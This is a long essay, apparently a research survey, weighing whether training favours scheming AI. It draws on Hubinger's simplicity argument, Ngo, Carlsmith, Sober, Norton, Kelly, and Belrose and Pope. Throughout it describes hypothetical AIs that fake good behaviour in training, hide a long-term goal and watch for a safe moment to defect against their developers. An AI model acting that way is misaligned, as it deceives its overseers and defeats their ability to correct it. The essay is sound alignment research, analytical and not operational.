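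A built-in goal takes the longest description. If the developers want something as complicated as the satisfaction of human preferences, the parameters have to encode all of it. A pointer is shorter, because the world model already contains a description of what the developers want, but it has to point at exactly the right thing. A system might point at what one particular person says, or at a number in a computer's memory, and thorough testing would reveal cases where these differ from what the developers want. Hubinger compares this with a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be a human.

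The schemer needs neither the built-in goal nor the pointer. Almost any goal that reaches far enough into the future will do, because a system with such a goal can work out that it should please the developers for now. Training can therefore select the shortest of a very large number of goals. If the developers want something more complicated, the built-in goal and the pointer both get longer, but the schemer's goal does not. Hubinger concludes that the schemer will be the simplest of the three if the developers' aim is complicated enough.

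He gives the argument in two forms, one that counts the systems of each kind and one that compares the shortest of each. Under a prior of 2⁻ᴷ the two are connected, because the probability of a kind is proportional to a sum over its members:

$$P(\text{kind}) \propto \sum_i 2^{-K_i}$$

One 10-bit goal contributes as much to this sum as 1,024 goals of 20 bits each. Schemers could therefore gain from one very short goal or from a great many longer ones. Comparing only the shortest goals ignores the contribution of the longer ones. Critics also dispute whether it makes sense to count possible goals at all.

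Hubinger thinks schemers have one disadvantage, which is that they need extra computation to reason from their own goal to the conclusion that they should do well in training. A training process that strongly favoured fast algorithms would therefore disfavour them. He doesn't expect this to help much, because he thinks such a process would produce systems that predict badly, so developers would avoid it.

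All of this assumes that training ends in roughly the same place whatever route it takes. Hubinger leans slightly towards that assumption, but he also considers the case where accidents early in training affect the result. An AI might first acquire a rough goal, such as collecting gold coins in the current game, and later learn that it is in training. SGD could then improve its performance by extending the goal into the distant future, since this would give the AI a reason to do whatever its trainers want. Hubinger calls this "a really short and simple modification", which describes the simplicity of the change rather than of the finished system.

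Robert Kirk disagrees in a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He argues that caring about the distant future may require a kind of planning that the AI does not yet have. He also argues that some rough goals an AI might have learned, such as starting to wrap up its work when a task is nearly over, have no obvious long-term version.

The argument ranks the systems but gives no measure of how far apart they are. Hubinger says that the bias towards schemers might be worth 10 bits or 10,000. Developers could perhaps offset 10 bits with something as easy as combining several models, while 10,000 might require a fundamental change in how they train AI. In replies to readers, he still put the chance of getting schemers at about 90 percent if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments indefinitely, but he asked them not to take the number too seriously.

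### Compressing goals as scientists compress theories

In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, describes how an AI's goals might become simpler over time. The essay begins with examples from science. Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity, and evolutionary theory explained most animal behaviour as the result of traits that increased genetic fitness. In each case, scientists came to see a set of beliefs as examples of something simpler and broader.

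Ngo thinks that minds can do the same with their values. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as anyone else and comes to care mainly about maximizing welfare, a goal that explains many of those intuitions. Similarly, training might reward an AI for curiosity, for getting access to more tools and for stockpiling resources, and the AI might come to see all of these as ways of gaining power over the world. It could keep doing what people wanted until it was in a position to act on its new goal.

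In 2024 Ngo set out a stronger version, though he did not fully endorse it. On this view, intelligence consists largely of finding patterns, which let a mind represent many separate facts more compactly. If the same pressure towards compactness acts on goals, more capable minds will tend to have simpler ones. The simplest goals are probably those that a mind can score by adding up many small pieces, with no limits of time or place. "Make as many of these molecules as possible" is one example, but "keep this room tidy" is less simple because it requires definitions of a room and of tidiness. A system that wanted to make as many molecules as possible would have a reason to scheme. If it schemed, it would behave in much the same way in training whatever its goal, so training could keep simplifying the goal without any change that the developers would notice.

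The analogy with science has some weaknesses. General relativity is simpler than its rivals only by some measures. Theories also have to agree with data, whereas nothing outside the mind corrects simplified values. According to Ngo, conservatism, the tendency to preserve the values one already has, constrains such values instead. He expects the first AIs with general human-level abilities to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more capacity than brains and less need to simplify.

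He also doubts that the simplest goals would be about molecules. A capable AI will have concepts at many scales, so "maximize power" could be quite simple for it, and "maximize human flourishing" might not be much more complicated.

A goal can also get a shorter description without changing much. Suppose an AI protects forty species of bird from a list and then learns that they are exactly the species native to one island. "Protect the island's native birds" is much shorter than the list but refers to the same birds. Ngo answers such objections by arguing that some goals stop making sense when the concepts behind them change. Someone who wanted to reach the edge of the Earth and then learned that the Earth is round would have to want something else, and Ngo expects the replacement to be simple. That is plausible for goals that rest on a mistake, but it is less clear why an AI that understood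 human welfare would find, as it learned more, that the concept no longer made sense.

### Where simplicity counts against scheming

Hubinger's argument works only if the developers want something complicated. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which he co-wrote, considers a case where they want something simple. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. This is difficult almost entirely because it requires knowledge of the world, which a schemer would need too. Once a model has that knowledge, the goal of predicting the next token takes very little to specify. According to the paper, this goal is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, so a schemer would have little or no advantage in simplicity over a model that just wants to predict.

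The model also needs some idea of where its data come from, which the paper calls a camera. The camera might be "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". Many descriptions fit the same training data but differ in unusual cases, such as a world with no humans left to collect text. The simplest approach might be to consider every possible source, including simulated ones, which the paper treats as a separate danger. Ruling out simulated sources makes the description longer.

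A schemer can avoid this complexity by adopting whichever camera would bring it the most power. But it still needs a camera for its own goal. A system that wants paperclips, for example, must be able to tell how many there are in any state of the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore treats the relative complexity of the cameras as the main question, and suggests that developers collect their data as straightforwardly as possible.

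This is only limited comfort, because developers usually go on to train language models with reinforcement learning. The paper warns that the right kind of helpful agent may take more to describe than an agent that simply pursues a goal. In 2022, Hubinger similarly put the chance of deception at about 30 percent if language modelling was the first route to AI that transforms the world, and at about 80 percent if reinforcement learning in complex environments was. Carlsmith does not see why predicting the next token should be much simpler than seeking reward, a rival motive in reinforcement learning.

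Simplicity would also count against scheming if schemers needed additional machinery. Hubinger's sum gives every system the same world model and optimizer, which Kirk's comment also challenges. To do well in training, a schemer must know exactly what its developers want, and its world model must contain a representation of this that its planning can use. If an honest system's world model contains the same representation, the honest system can use it as its goal, and that goal should be about as short as the schemer's. If the honest system's world model lacks it, the schemer's world model is longer. In both cases the schemer loses much of its advantage.

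Carlsmith adds that reasoning about when to defect might take up parameters. In the talk, Hubinger answers a similar question by saying that a schemer needs more computation but not a longer algorithm, because it can use the planning ability it already has to work out what its developers want while it runs. Who is right may depend on how the network is organized. A network with one all-purpose planner could use it for scheming too, but a network made up of many narrower heuristics might need separate parts for scheming.

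A schemer could save time by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out again for each input. The stored conclusion would take up parameters, however, and Carlsmith suggests that SGD might then keep it and remove the goal that led to it. Similarly, Ngo suggests in *Value systematization* that if a hidden goal rarely affects what an AI does, it might be simpler for the AI to care about human values directly. Both ideas are conjectures about what training would do, as is Hubinger's claim that a schemer's extra reasoning needs no extra parameters.

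### How large the advantage could be

Carlsmith thinks that schemers probably can have simpler goals, and tries to estimate how much this saves. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them for concepts as complicated as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes, on average, at most

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^4} = 10^6$$

parameters. Even if a schemer's goal took only one parameter, having that goal instead of honesty would save less than a millionth of the network.

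This overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty, if only to imitate it. The relevant measure is the extra complexity needed to turn a concept the network already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it is not obvious that someone who already has both concepts needs more mental machinery to pursue it than to pursue pleasure.

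Carlsmith illustrates how much simpler a schemer's goal might be by imagining that the network keeps its concepts in a numbered list. The developers' goal is number 12,634, reward is number 35,364, and some goal that would lead to scheming is among the first 100. In binary, these numbers have 14, 16 and at most 7 digits, so specifying the schemer's goal takes at least 7 fewer bits than specifying either of the others. He doubts that networks work this way.

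He uses similar reasoning to estimate that a schemer saves at most about 50 bits if the network has 2⁵⁰ possible goals. Labels of 50 bits are enough to tell that many goals apart, so efficient labels need no more than 50 bits on average. He assumes that the simplest goal available to a non-schemer has a label of about average length. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

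Carlsmith then compares the advantage of a simpler goal with the disadvantage of the schemer's extra reasoning. Suppose a network can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and a schemer needs ten of them, or 0.1 percent, to decide to play along. Even if the simpler goal takes a million fewer parameters to represent, that is only 0.0001 percent of the network. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably hurts schemers more than their simpler goals help them. Schemers may also need to keep checking whether it is safe to act against their developers, who might be setting traps for them, and this could take many more than ten steps.

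This comparison assumes that a given percentage of the computation matters about as much as the same percentage of the parameters, which nobody has shown. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". The calculation might not apply to a network that can do the extra reasoning alongside useful work, or one that can remember its decision from one input to the next. He also thinks both effects could easily be too small to matter compared with other factors, such as how early developers stop training.

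In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gives an overall probability of about 25 percent that standard training would make a goal-directed AI of somewhat more than human ability into a schemer. He gives the simplicity arguments little weight in this estimate, and gives more to the looser argument that very many different goals would lead an AI to scheme.

### From bits to odds

Whether fifty parameters in a trillion matter depends on how simplicity affects training, and Carlsmith distinguishes two possibilities. A simpler goal might help only by freeing parameters that the network can use to earn more reward. In that case fifty parameters would make almost no difference, because they are such a small share of the network. Alternatively, training might favour simple algorithms even when they earn no more reward. The number of bits could then matter a great deal, however large the network is.

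Suppose that, among systems that do equally well in training, the probability of getting a given system with a complexity of K bits is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, as in Solomonoff's prior. If a schemer is 50 bits simpler than a non-schemer, the odds in its favour are 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about 10¹⁵ to 1.

But training might have a much weaker bias of the same kind. Let the probability be proportional to 2⁻ˢᴷ, where s is a positive number that sets the strength of the bias. For a difference of Δ bits, the odds are then

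$$2^{s\Delta} \text{ to } 1$$

The table gives these odds for a difference of 50 bits, and for the 10 and 10,000 bits that Hubinger mentions.

| Difference | s = 1 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 |
| 50 bits | about 10¹⁵ to 1 | 32 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10,000 bits | about 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1 | about 10³⁰¹ to 1 | about 10³⁰ to 1 |

So a 50-bit advantage could make scheming almost certain or barely more likely than the alternative, depending on s. Nobody has measured s for the goals of a trained AI, or shown that the bias has this form. A forecaster would also need to know the size of the advantage, because a 10,000-bit advantage would be decisive even with the weakest bias in the table.

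Carlsmith's estimate therefore shows that the advantage is a tiny share of the network, which does not settle whether its effect is tiny. Carlsmith does not assume that SGD selects systems in proportion to their simplicity, although he understands Hubinger to be imagining something of the sort. The closest theoretical support he discusses is the Levin bound. As he understands it, if we set a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a function f satisfies

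$$p(f) \le 2^{-K(f) + c}$$

where c is a constant that does not depend on f. This is only an upper limit. It means that very complicated functions are rare, but a simple function could be rare too. Carlsmith suspects that the result says little, because it seems to hold for any way of choosing the parameters at random, though he adds that Mingard disagrees. The bound also concerns whole functions before training, whereas the argument about scheming needs a bias among goals after it.

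Even very long odds in favour of schemers would not be decisive if something else in training worked against them. Carlsmith notes that if each step of SGD can halve the range of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. But the steps would have to favour the non-schemer for some reason, such as the extra computation that a schemer's reasoning requires.

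### A schemer that wants hydrogen

If training selects strongly for simple goals and the route it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with something close to the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever its developers trained it to do. Carlsmith imagines that this goal is to maximize hydrogen. An AI that had spent its whole training collecting gold coins would then secretly aim to maximize hydrogen. By the same reasoning, AIs with similar knowledge but completely different jobs should tend to share one hidden goal. Researchers could in principle test this by training similar networks on unrelated tasks, but they would need a reliable way to identify a network's goal.

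Carlsmith is sceptical of the prediction. It does not match the usual stories about scheming, in which the AI wants something that grew out of its training, such as gold for the rest of time. Human evolution offers little support for it either, because natural selection favoured people who reproduced, and the things people want have a fairly clear connection to reproduction. Carlsmith adds that the outcome of evolution probably depends heavily on the route it takes, so it is weak evidence about a training process whose outcome does not.

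A defender of the view could answer that training affects which concepts are simple. People find "threat" a simpler concept than "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered more to their ancestors, and an AI trained on gold coins might similarly find gold simpler than hydrogen. But training should also simplify the developers' goal and the reward, which the schemer's rivals pursue, because both are especially prominent in training. A schemer's goal might still be the simplest, but the freedom to have goals unrelated to training would give the schemer a smaller advantage.

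Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken a common motive for scheming, which is to protect one's goal from change. Suppose an AI wants gold and knows that training will keep simplifying its goal even if it plays along. It would expect to end up wanting something else, so playing along would not get it more gold. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that the AI might play along anyway, because training might turn out to favour its goal. Carlsmith replies that an AI has no clear reason to expect this if it can tell that its goal is not the simplest.

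## The view that simplicity stands in for known facts

Hubinger argues that if two algorithms do equally well in training, we should expect the shorter one, which treats simplicity as a reason in its own right. Two philosophers of science, Elliott Sober and John Norton, deny that simplicity is ever such a reason in science. In *Reconstructing the Past* (1988), Sober wrote that "Appeal to simplicity is a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory". Norton quotes this sentence in *Simplicity as a Surrogate* (2021), a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, and defends the idea with examples from several sciences.

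Both reject the rule that when two hypotheses account for the evidence, the simpler one is more likely to be true. On the surrogate view, a justified appeal to simplicity is shorthand for facts about the case, which the audience usually knows already. These facts vary so much from case to case that no single meaning of "simple" covers them all.

For Norton, this is part of a broader claim that facts about the subject, not general rules, justify every good inference from evidence to something beyond it. Reiss (2019) gives an example in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*. Physicists can measure the mass of a few electrons and conclude that all electrons have that mass, because they know that particles of one kind are alike. Weighing a few gold coins doesn't justify the conclusion that all gold coins weigh the same, even though the inference has the same form, because we know different things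 about coins. If one government minted all the world's gold coins to a single standard, weighing a few would justify that conclusion.

### Birds on a beach

Norton imagines a line of bird footprints across smooth sand, alternating left and right. The obvious explanation is that one bird walked there. But two one-legged birds could have made the same track, with the second hopping behind the first and landing in just the right places. If asked why we ignore this possibility, we would probably say that one bird is simpler.

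Further along the beach, tracks cross the sand in every direction. Most people would conclude that a flock had made them, even though one bird is still the simplest explanation. A single bird could have walked, flown to a new spot and walked again until it had made them all. Isaac Newton's rule that we should assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible seems to favour one bird both times.

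Our knowledge of birds explains both judgments. One-legged birds are rare and don't follow each other in step. Flocks are common on beaches, and a lone bird rarely covers a whole beach in tracks. "One bird is simpler" was shorthand for some of this knowledge, and it stopped working when the relevant facts changed.

Counting causes can also be ambiguous. A theory that treats a gas as a continuous fluid seems to posit one thing, while a theory that treats it as molecules seems to posit about 10²⁴. But a continuous fluid can be divided into infinitely many parts, so if we count parts, the molecular theory posits fewer things.

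### When one cause is likelier than two

Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, uses a small probability calculation to make the background assumptions explicit. Al and Beth are in a room overlooking a lake, and each comes to believe that a sailboat with a red sail is on the lake. They may have been looking at the same object or at two different ones, and the explanation with one object is simpler.

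Let c be the chance that any given object on the lake is a red-sailed boat. Let a be the chance that someone who looks at such a boat forms the belief, and m the chance that someone who looks at something else does. (Sober allows these chances to differ between Al and Beth.) The probability that both form the belief is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{same object:}\quad & c\,a^2 + (1-c)\,m^2\\
\text{different objects:}\quad & \left(c\,a + (1-c)\,m\right)^2
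\end{aligned}$$

The first probability is larger by c(1 − c)(a − m)². This difference is positive as long as some but not all objects are red-sailed boats and what people look at affects what they believe. The matching beliefs are therefore evidence that Al and Beth are looking at a single object. But this assumes that they react in similar ways. If Beth reported a red sail mainly when she was looking at something other than a red-sailed boat, the match would be evidence for two objects.

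Two objects may be more probable overall even when the evidence favours one. Suppose c is 0.1, a is 0.9 and m is 0.01. The match is then about 8.3 times as likely if they looked at the same object. If each of them picked an object at random, the odds against their picking the same one were 4 to 1 with five objects on the lake and 19 to 1 with twenty. So the single-object explanation, though equally simple in both cases, is more probable by about 2 to 1 with five objects and less probable by slightly more than 2 to 1 with twenty.

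Biologists reason similarly when they explain hair in so many mammal species by supposing that a common ancestor had it. According to Sober, this inference is justified if a species is more likely to have hair when its ancestor did than when it didn't. That condition is a claim about how evolution works, and it doesn't require nature to be simple in general.

### The right scale for the data

Norton uses curve fitting to show how a preference for short descriptions depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the true relationship is y = x, and we have fairly precise measurements for values of x from 0 to 0.9. A common procedure is to try a constant, then a straight line, then a parabola and so on, and to stop when a more complicated curve doesn't fit much better. Here it stops at the straight line, which is correct.

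Now suppose we had recorded z = arcsin x, the angle whose sine is x, instead of x. We have lost no information, but the true relationship has become

$$y = \sin z = z - \frac{z^3}{6} + \frac{z^5}{120} - \dots$$

The series has infinitely many terms, so the procedure never reaches the truth. Norton fitted curves with powers of z up to the fourth. They all fit the data closely but were inaccurate outside it. For example, if the points are spread evenly over the range of z, the best straight line stays within 0.07 of the true value throughout that range. But at x = 1, just outside the data, it gives 1.33 instead of the true value of 1.

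Conversely, if y = z were the true relationship, z would be the right variable, and using x would require the endless series. So neither variable is simpler in itself, and choosing between them takes knowledge of the process. For example, if a signal weakens because the air absorbs it, the logarithm of its strength falls in a straight line with distance. If it weakens only because it spreads out, the logarithm of its strength falls in a straight line with the logarithm of distance. A scientist who knows which process is at work can choose the scale on which the relationship is simple, and then look for a simple curve.

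Whole theories can also become simpler when the language used to state them changes. In 1920 the astronomer George Ellery Hale admitted that the complications of relativity were too much for him. In 1973 a standard textbook described general relativity as having the simplest geometric foundation of any theory physicists had ever conceived. Norton attributes the change to the mathematical language physicists had adopted by then, which suited the theory.

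### Which curve to try first

When nineteenth-century astronomers discovered a comet, they had to work out its orbit from a few observations. An object that moves under the Sun's gravity alone follows a curve of the form

$$r = \frac{L}{1 + e\cos\theta}$$

where r is its distance from the Sun, θ is its angle from the perihelion, L sets the size of the curve and e sets its shape. The curve is a circle if e = 0, an ellipse if e is between 0 and 1, a parabola if e = 1 and a hyperbola if e is greater than 1. Norton quotes an 1861 treatise which says that astronomers customarily tried a parabola first, then an ellipse, and a hyperbola only if both failed.

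They did this because they knew that comets usually have very elongated orbits and are visible only near the Sun, where such orbits are almost the same as a parabola. If a comet's closest approach to the Sun is at the Earth's distance, then a quarter of the way round the Sun from that point it is at 2 times that distance on a parabola and 1.99 times on an ellipse with an eccentricity of 0.99. The two orbits differ greatly only far from the Sun, where the ellipse turns back at 199 times the Earth's distance and the parabola never turns back. Norton suggests that the ellipse came second because comets on ellipses return, which gives us more chances to see them.

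Simplicity alone doesn't explain why astronomers tried a parabola first for comets. A parabola leaves one fewer number to find than an ellipse, because it fixes e at 1, but a circle fixes e too, and a straight line is simpler than both by most measures. Astronomers ruled out the circle and the line because they knew that comets don't move that way. Norton allows that the choice of a parabola was partly arbitrary, since they could have started with an ellipse too long to tell from a parabola. Hall's change to the law of gravity would also have altered the standard list of curves for planets, by making a slowly turning ellipse the first one to try.

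Tide prediction is a strong example of known facts guiding the choice of a formula. The generic way to describe a repeating pattern is to add up waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on in some fixed period. Norton found no serious attempt to do this for tides. Since 1867, forecasters have instead taken their waves mainly from the motions of the Moon and the Sun. The Moon produces a wave that repeats about every 12 hours and 25 minutes, and the Sun produces one that repeats every 12 hours. The US government's standard list of 37 waves is not simple, but it rests on knowledge of what causes tides.

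### Kelly's efficiency argument

The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends a general preference for simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. Kelly and Genin (2014), in *Complexity, Ockham's Razor, and Truth*, point out that the world often isn't simple. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, accepts that simplicity cannot indicate what is true. A rule that always gives the answer "simple" is like a broken thermometer that shows the same temperature whatever the weather.

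But fixed advice can still be useful. Kelly imagines a resident of a small town who directs every lost driver to the highway. She doesn't know where any of them are going, but the advice helps them all, because a driver who ignores it may have to turn back.

His simplest scientific example is a machine that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals, and a scientist who must work out how many. Following Ockham's razor means always answering with the number seen so far. Suppose two particles have appeared and the scientist guesses that the total will be three. If no third particle appears for a very long time, she must eventually switch to "two", or she would never reach the truth if the total is two. The third particle might then appear, forcing her to change her mind a second time. If she had answered "two" instead of guessing three, she would have changed her mind only once.

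Kelly proves a general version in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (2007). He judges a method by how many wrong answers it gives, how many reversals it makes and how late the reversals come. A method minimizes all three in the worst case if and only if it always chooses the simplest theory that fits the evidence and keeps that theory for as long as it remains the simplest. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson extend the argument to methods that involve chance in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*.

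Norton accepts that starting with simple hypotheses is a good way to search. In 1929 Edwin Hubble proposed that distant galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance. He could have fitted a curve with ten powers of distance, but a straight line was easier to work with, and if it was wrong, new data would have exposed the error sooner. Starting with the straight line is good advice even if straight lines are no more likely to be true than complicated curves. Norton therefore treats Kelly's result as a search heuristic that doesn't support the rule he is attacking.

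Kelly argues that avoiding reversals is more than a convenience, because taking the most direct route to the truth is part of seeking it. But Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, points out that Kelly's theorem gives us no confidence in any particular prediction. A theory could agree with standard aerodynamics about every flight so far and still predict that planes will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Kelly's result favours the standard theory because adopting it avoids needless reversals in the long run, but this gives someone boarding a plane tomorrow no reason to think the standard theory will be right about that flight.

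The theorem's assumptions have critics too. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* complains that the theorem's focus on the worst case seems designed to make Ockham's razor win. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notes *Occam's Razor*, is not fully convinced by how Kelly and his collaborators define terms such as "complexity", but expects they can fix this.

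A forecaster of AI is in the same position as the passenger, because the forecaster has to predict what the next training run will produce. Kelly's result might be a reason to test the hypothesis of a simple goal first, but it is no reason to expect SGD to produce a simple goal. The result is about how an investigator should choose between theories, and nothing in SGD is designed to minimize changes of mind.

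### Whether facts are enough

One worry about the surrogate view is that people had to learn the background facts too. For example, the rarity of one-legged birds so far fits both the hypothesis that they will stay rare and the hypothesis that they are rare only until 2050. Kelly thinks that only Ockham's razor can narrow the infinitely many possible explanations down to one. Norton has to answer by citing further facts, and it is unclear whether this can go on forever or where it could stop. The worry matters less for forecasts about AI, because all sides already assume that networks will not suddenly start to learn in a different way.

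Reiss agrees with Norton that no universal rule of induction works, but denies that facts alone justify inductive inferences. One of his examples comes from Norton's own book. Early crystallographers could examine a single sample and draw conclusions about the whole substance because they relied on René-Just Haüy's theory that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. The theory was false, so a fact can't have justified the inference. Social scientists similarly assume that people are rational, though they know this is not strictly true. Reiss thinks that the important question is when a false assumption is good enough for the purpose at hand, and that Norton's theory obscures this question.

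Others object that facts cannot settle what an inference is for. Daniel Steel, in *The Facts of the Matter*, argues that the main disputes between theories of induction are about its proper aims and standards. Two formulas that Sober discusses illustrate this. Both score a family of curves by how well its best member fits the data, minus a penalty for the number k of adjustable parameters:

$$\text{AIC} = \log L - k \qquad\qquad \text{BIC} = \log L - \frac{k}{2}\log n$$

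Here L is the probability that the best curve gives to the data, and n is the number of data points. With 1,000 points, the penalty for each extra parameter is 1 under AIC and about 3.5 under BIC. If an extra parameter raises log L by 2, AIC favours the more complicated family and BIC favours the simpler one. Two statisticians could therefore agree on all the facts and disagree about how much simplicity should count. AIC estimates how well a family will predict new data, while BIC estimates how well its members fit the existing data on average, so the choice depends partly on what the statisticians want to know.

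These objections count more against Norton's claim that only facts justify inductions than against the idea that an appeal to simplicity needs support from something specific to the case. Sober's version of that idea is fairly easy to reconcile with the objections, since he thinks simpler hypotheses are sometimes better supported by the evidence, sometimes more probable beforehand and sometimes less prone to fitting noise.

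### What would have to be true of training

Neither Sober nor Norton discusses the goals of AI systems in these works, so applying their view to those goals is an inference. On their view, "training will probably produce a schemer because schemers are simpler" can be a good argument only if it is shorthand for facts about the network's architecture, the training method and the data.

The architecture affects which algorithms need few parameters, much as the choice between x and z affects which curves need few terms. A goal that is short in English or Python might need many parameters in a particular network. The training method determines whether using fewer parameters makes an algorithm more likely to emerge, and by how much. The data affect which concepts the network learns and which kinds of system can do well in training. If experiments showed that networks are biased towards simple functions,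 that would be the kind of fact that can justify a simplicity argument, at least for networks like those tested.

Kelly makes a related point about learning methods that search for the shortest description of their data. He says that in practice people have to adapt the method's coding scheme to the problem, because a general preference for brevity is not enough.

The bird tracks have a fairly close parallel in AI. Suppose a system does well on forty different tasks. It might have a single motive that covers them all, as one bird could have made all the tracks, or forty separate habits. Whether to expect the single motive depends on how training builds motives, even though it may sound simpler.

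One of Sober's examples from psychology suggests that it may not even be clear which hypothesis is simpler. Egoism is the theory that everything people ultimately want is some benefit to themselves. Its rival says that people ultimately want some things for themselves and some for others. Egoism posits fewer kinds of ultimate desire, but to explain why people help each other, it must also posit a belief that helping will benefit them. Similarly, a reward-seeker has one goal, but it also needs beliefs about what the grader rewards in each task. A system with forty habits could do without those beliefs.

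None of this makes scheming unlikely. Hubinger could meet the demand by showing that schemers' goals take fewer parameters in real networks, and that training selects for this strongly enough to matter. Those facts would support the conclusion even if no one described schemers as simple.

### Simple beliefs and simple goals

Whether networks' bias towards simplicity extends to goals depends on why they have it. If they have it because real patterns tend to be simple, that explains simple beliefs but not simple goals, since, as Carlsmith notes, there are no true goals to find. A network predicts tides better if it finds the pattern they follow, but a system that seeks gold is no more accurate than one that seeks hydrogen. A preference for simple goals could still arise as a side effect, but we would need to explain why a bias that helps with facts would extend to goals.

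The reply is that a network's goals and beliefs share a limited supply of parameters, so parameters saved on either can be used for other work that earns reward. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to think that SGD favours simplicity. If networks with random parameters already tend to compute simple functions, that bias might also apply to goals, since it applies to whatever the network computes.

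So the lack of true goals removes one reason to expect simple goals, but other reasons remain. The pressure from limited parameters, however, could be much weaker for goals than for beliefs. On Carlsmith's estimates, a schemer's simpler goal could save at most 50 parameters, while making a single million-parameter concept 1 percent more compact would save 10,000.

The explanations also have different implications for larger networks. If goals become simple because parameters are scarce, the effect should weaken as networks gain spare parameters. If it comes from a bias networks have before training, extra parameters need not weaken it. If it is a side effect of methods developers chose to improve prediction, it will depend on whether the parts of a network that hold its goals develop the same way as the parts that predict.

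## The view that these arguments are almost no evidence

On the surrogate view, an argument that training favours schemers could still be good if facts about training supported it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think the usual arguments have almost no such support. In the AI Optimists essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they put the chance that scheming will emerge on its own at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Carlsmith's figure is about 25 percent, but it applies only to an AI that pursues goals and understands its training.

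### Counting schemers

Their main target is the counting argument, which Carlsmith illustrates with an AI that earns reward for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer that does well must want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them over the long term and expects good behaviour in training to help it get them. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to doing well without scheming, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

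Carlsmith separates a strict version of the counting argument from a looser one. The strict version infers that SGD will probably produce a schemer because schemers outnumber the other systems that earn high reward. That would follow if SGD were equally likely to produce any of these systems, but he sees no clear reason to believe this. A man who prefers Mexican food may still eat Mexican in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. SGD may likewise have an inductive bias toward non-schemers, which the count leaves out.

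Carlsmith finds the looser version more persuasive. In this version, a system could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves real weight unless we have a good reason to think training will avoid it. The argument still depends on there being many ways. An AI could seek reward because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, but he wouldn't give this much weight just because nobody has ruled it out. Carlsmith admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled. He also worries that it moves him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

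### The same reasoning about overfitting

Belrose and Pope argue that the reasoning behind both versions also wrongly predicts that networks will overfit, meaning that they will match their training data but fail on new cases. It predicts this because most of the functions that match any set of training data are wrong nearly everywhere else.

One of their examples is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets the 992 problems right could give any answer to each of the others, so the number of such functions is

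$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008}$$

On average, these functions get one new problem in 19,999 right. If SGD picked one of them at random, the network would almost certainly be useless at addition. But networks trained on this task do get new problems right, and large networks mostly don't overfit, though they can. Researchers have deliberately produced networks that match the training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data.

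In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the pseudonymous blogger Gyges compares such reasoning to the creationist claim that working proteins could never have evolved because so few amino acid sequences work. Evolution keeps and modifies sequences that work rather than drawing new ones at random. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96 percent alike. Training also works in small steps, mostly on data that people produced.

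That objection is stronger against arguments about all possible minds than against Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith counts only systems that already earn high reward, so he has allowed for selection by reward. If a schemer and an honest system behave identically in training, reward cannot select between them. If training favours one, it must be for another reason, such as the extra reasoning the schemer has to do.

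In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith also questions how much we can learn about scheming from the failed prediction about overfitting. Suppose the man in the restaurant example lives in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and he went golfing last week. Counting would have led us to expect a cinema, but it isn't clear that this mistake should much change our guess about where he ate. It would be relevant if we learned something about his tastes that applied to both choices. Likewise, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against schemers. The obvious candidate is a bias towards simple functions, and Hubinger thinks that such a bias favours schemers.

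### How counting becomes a preference for simplicity

In his reply to the essay, Hubinger says he has never treated all functions as equally likely and denies that his argument assumes a uniform distribution over goals. He thinks one should count the programs, or the network parameter settings, that produce each result.

Counting programs instead of functions can reverse the conclusion. Suppose some data points lie along a line, and consider all programs that are 100 bits long. If specifying the line takes 20 bits and the program ignores the other 80, then 2⁸⁰ programs produce the line. A program that memorizes the points might need 40 bits to list them and 30 more to fix its answers everywhere else. Those 30 bits can be set in 2³⁰ ways, so there are about a billion memorizing functions and only one line. But each memorizing function leaves only 30 bits free, so 2³⁰ programs produce it, which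 makes 2³⁰ × 2³⁰ = 2⁶⁰ memorizing programs in all. Programs for the line outnumber them by 2²⁰, or about a million, to one.

In general, if a function's shortest program takes K bits, then its share of the programs of some greater length L is at least about

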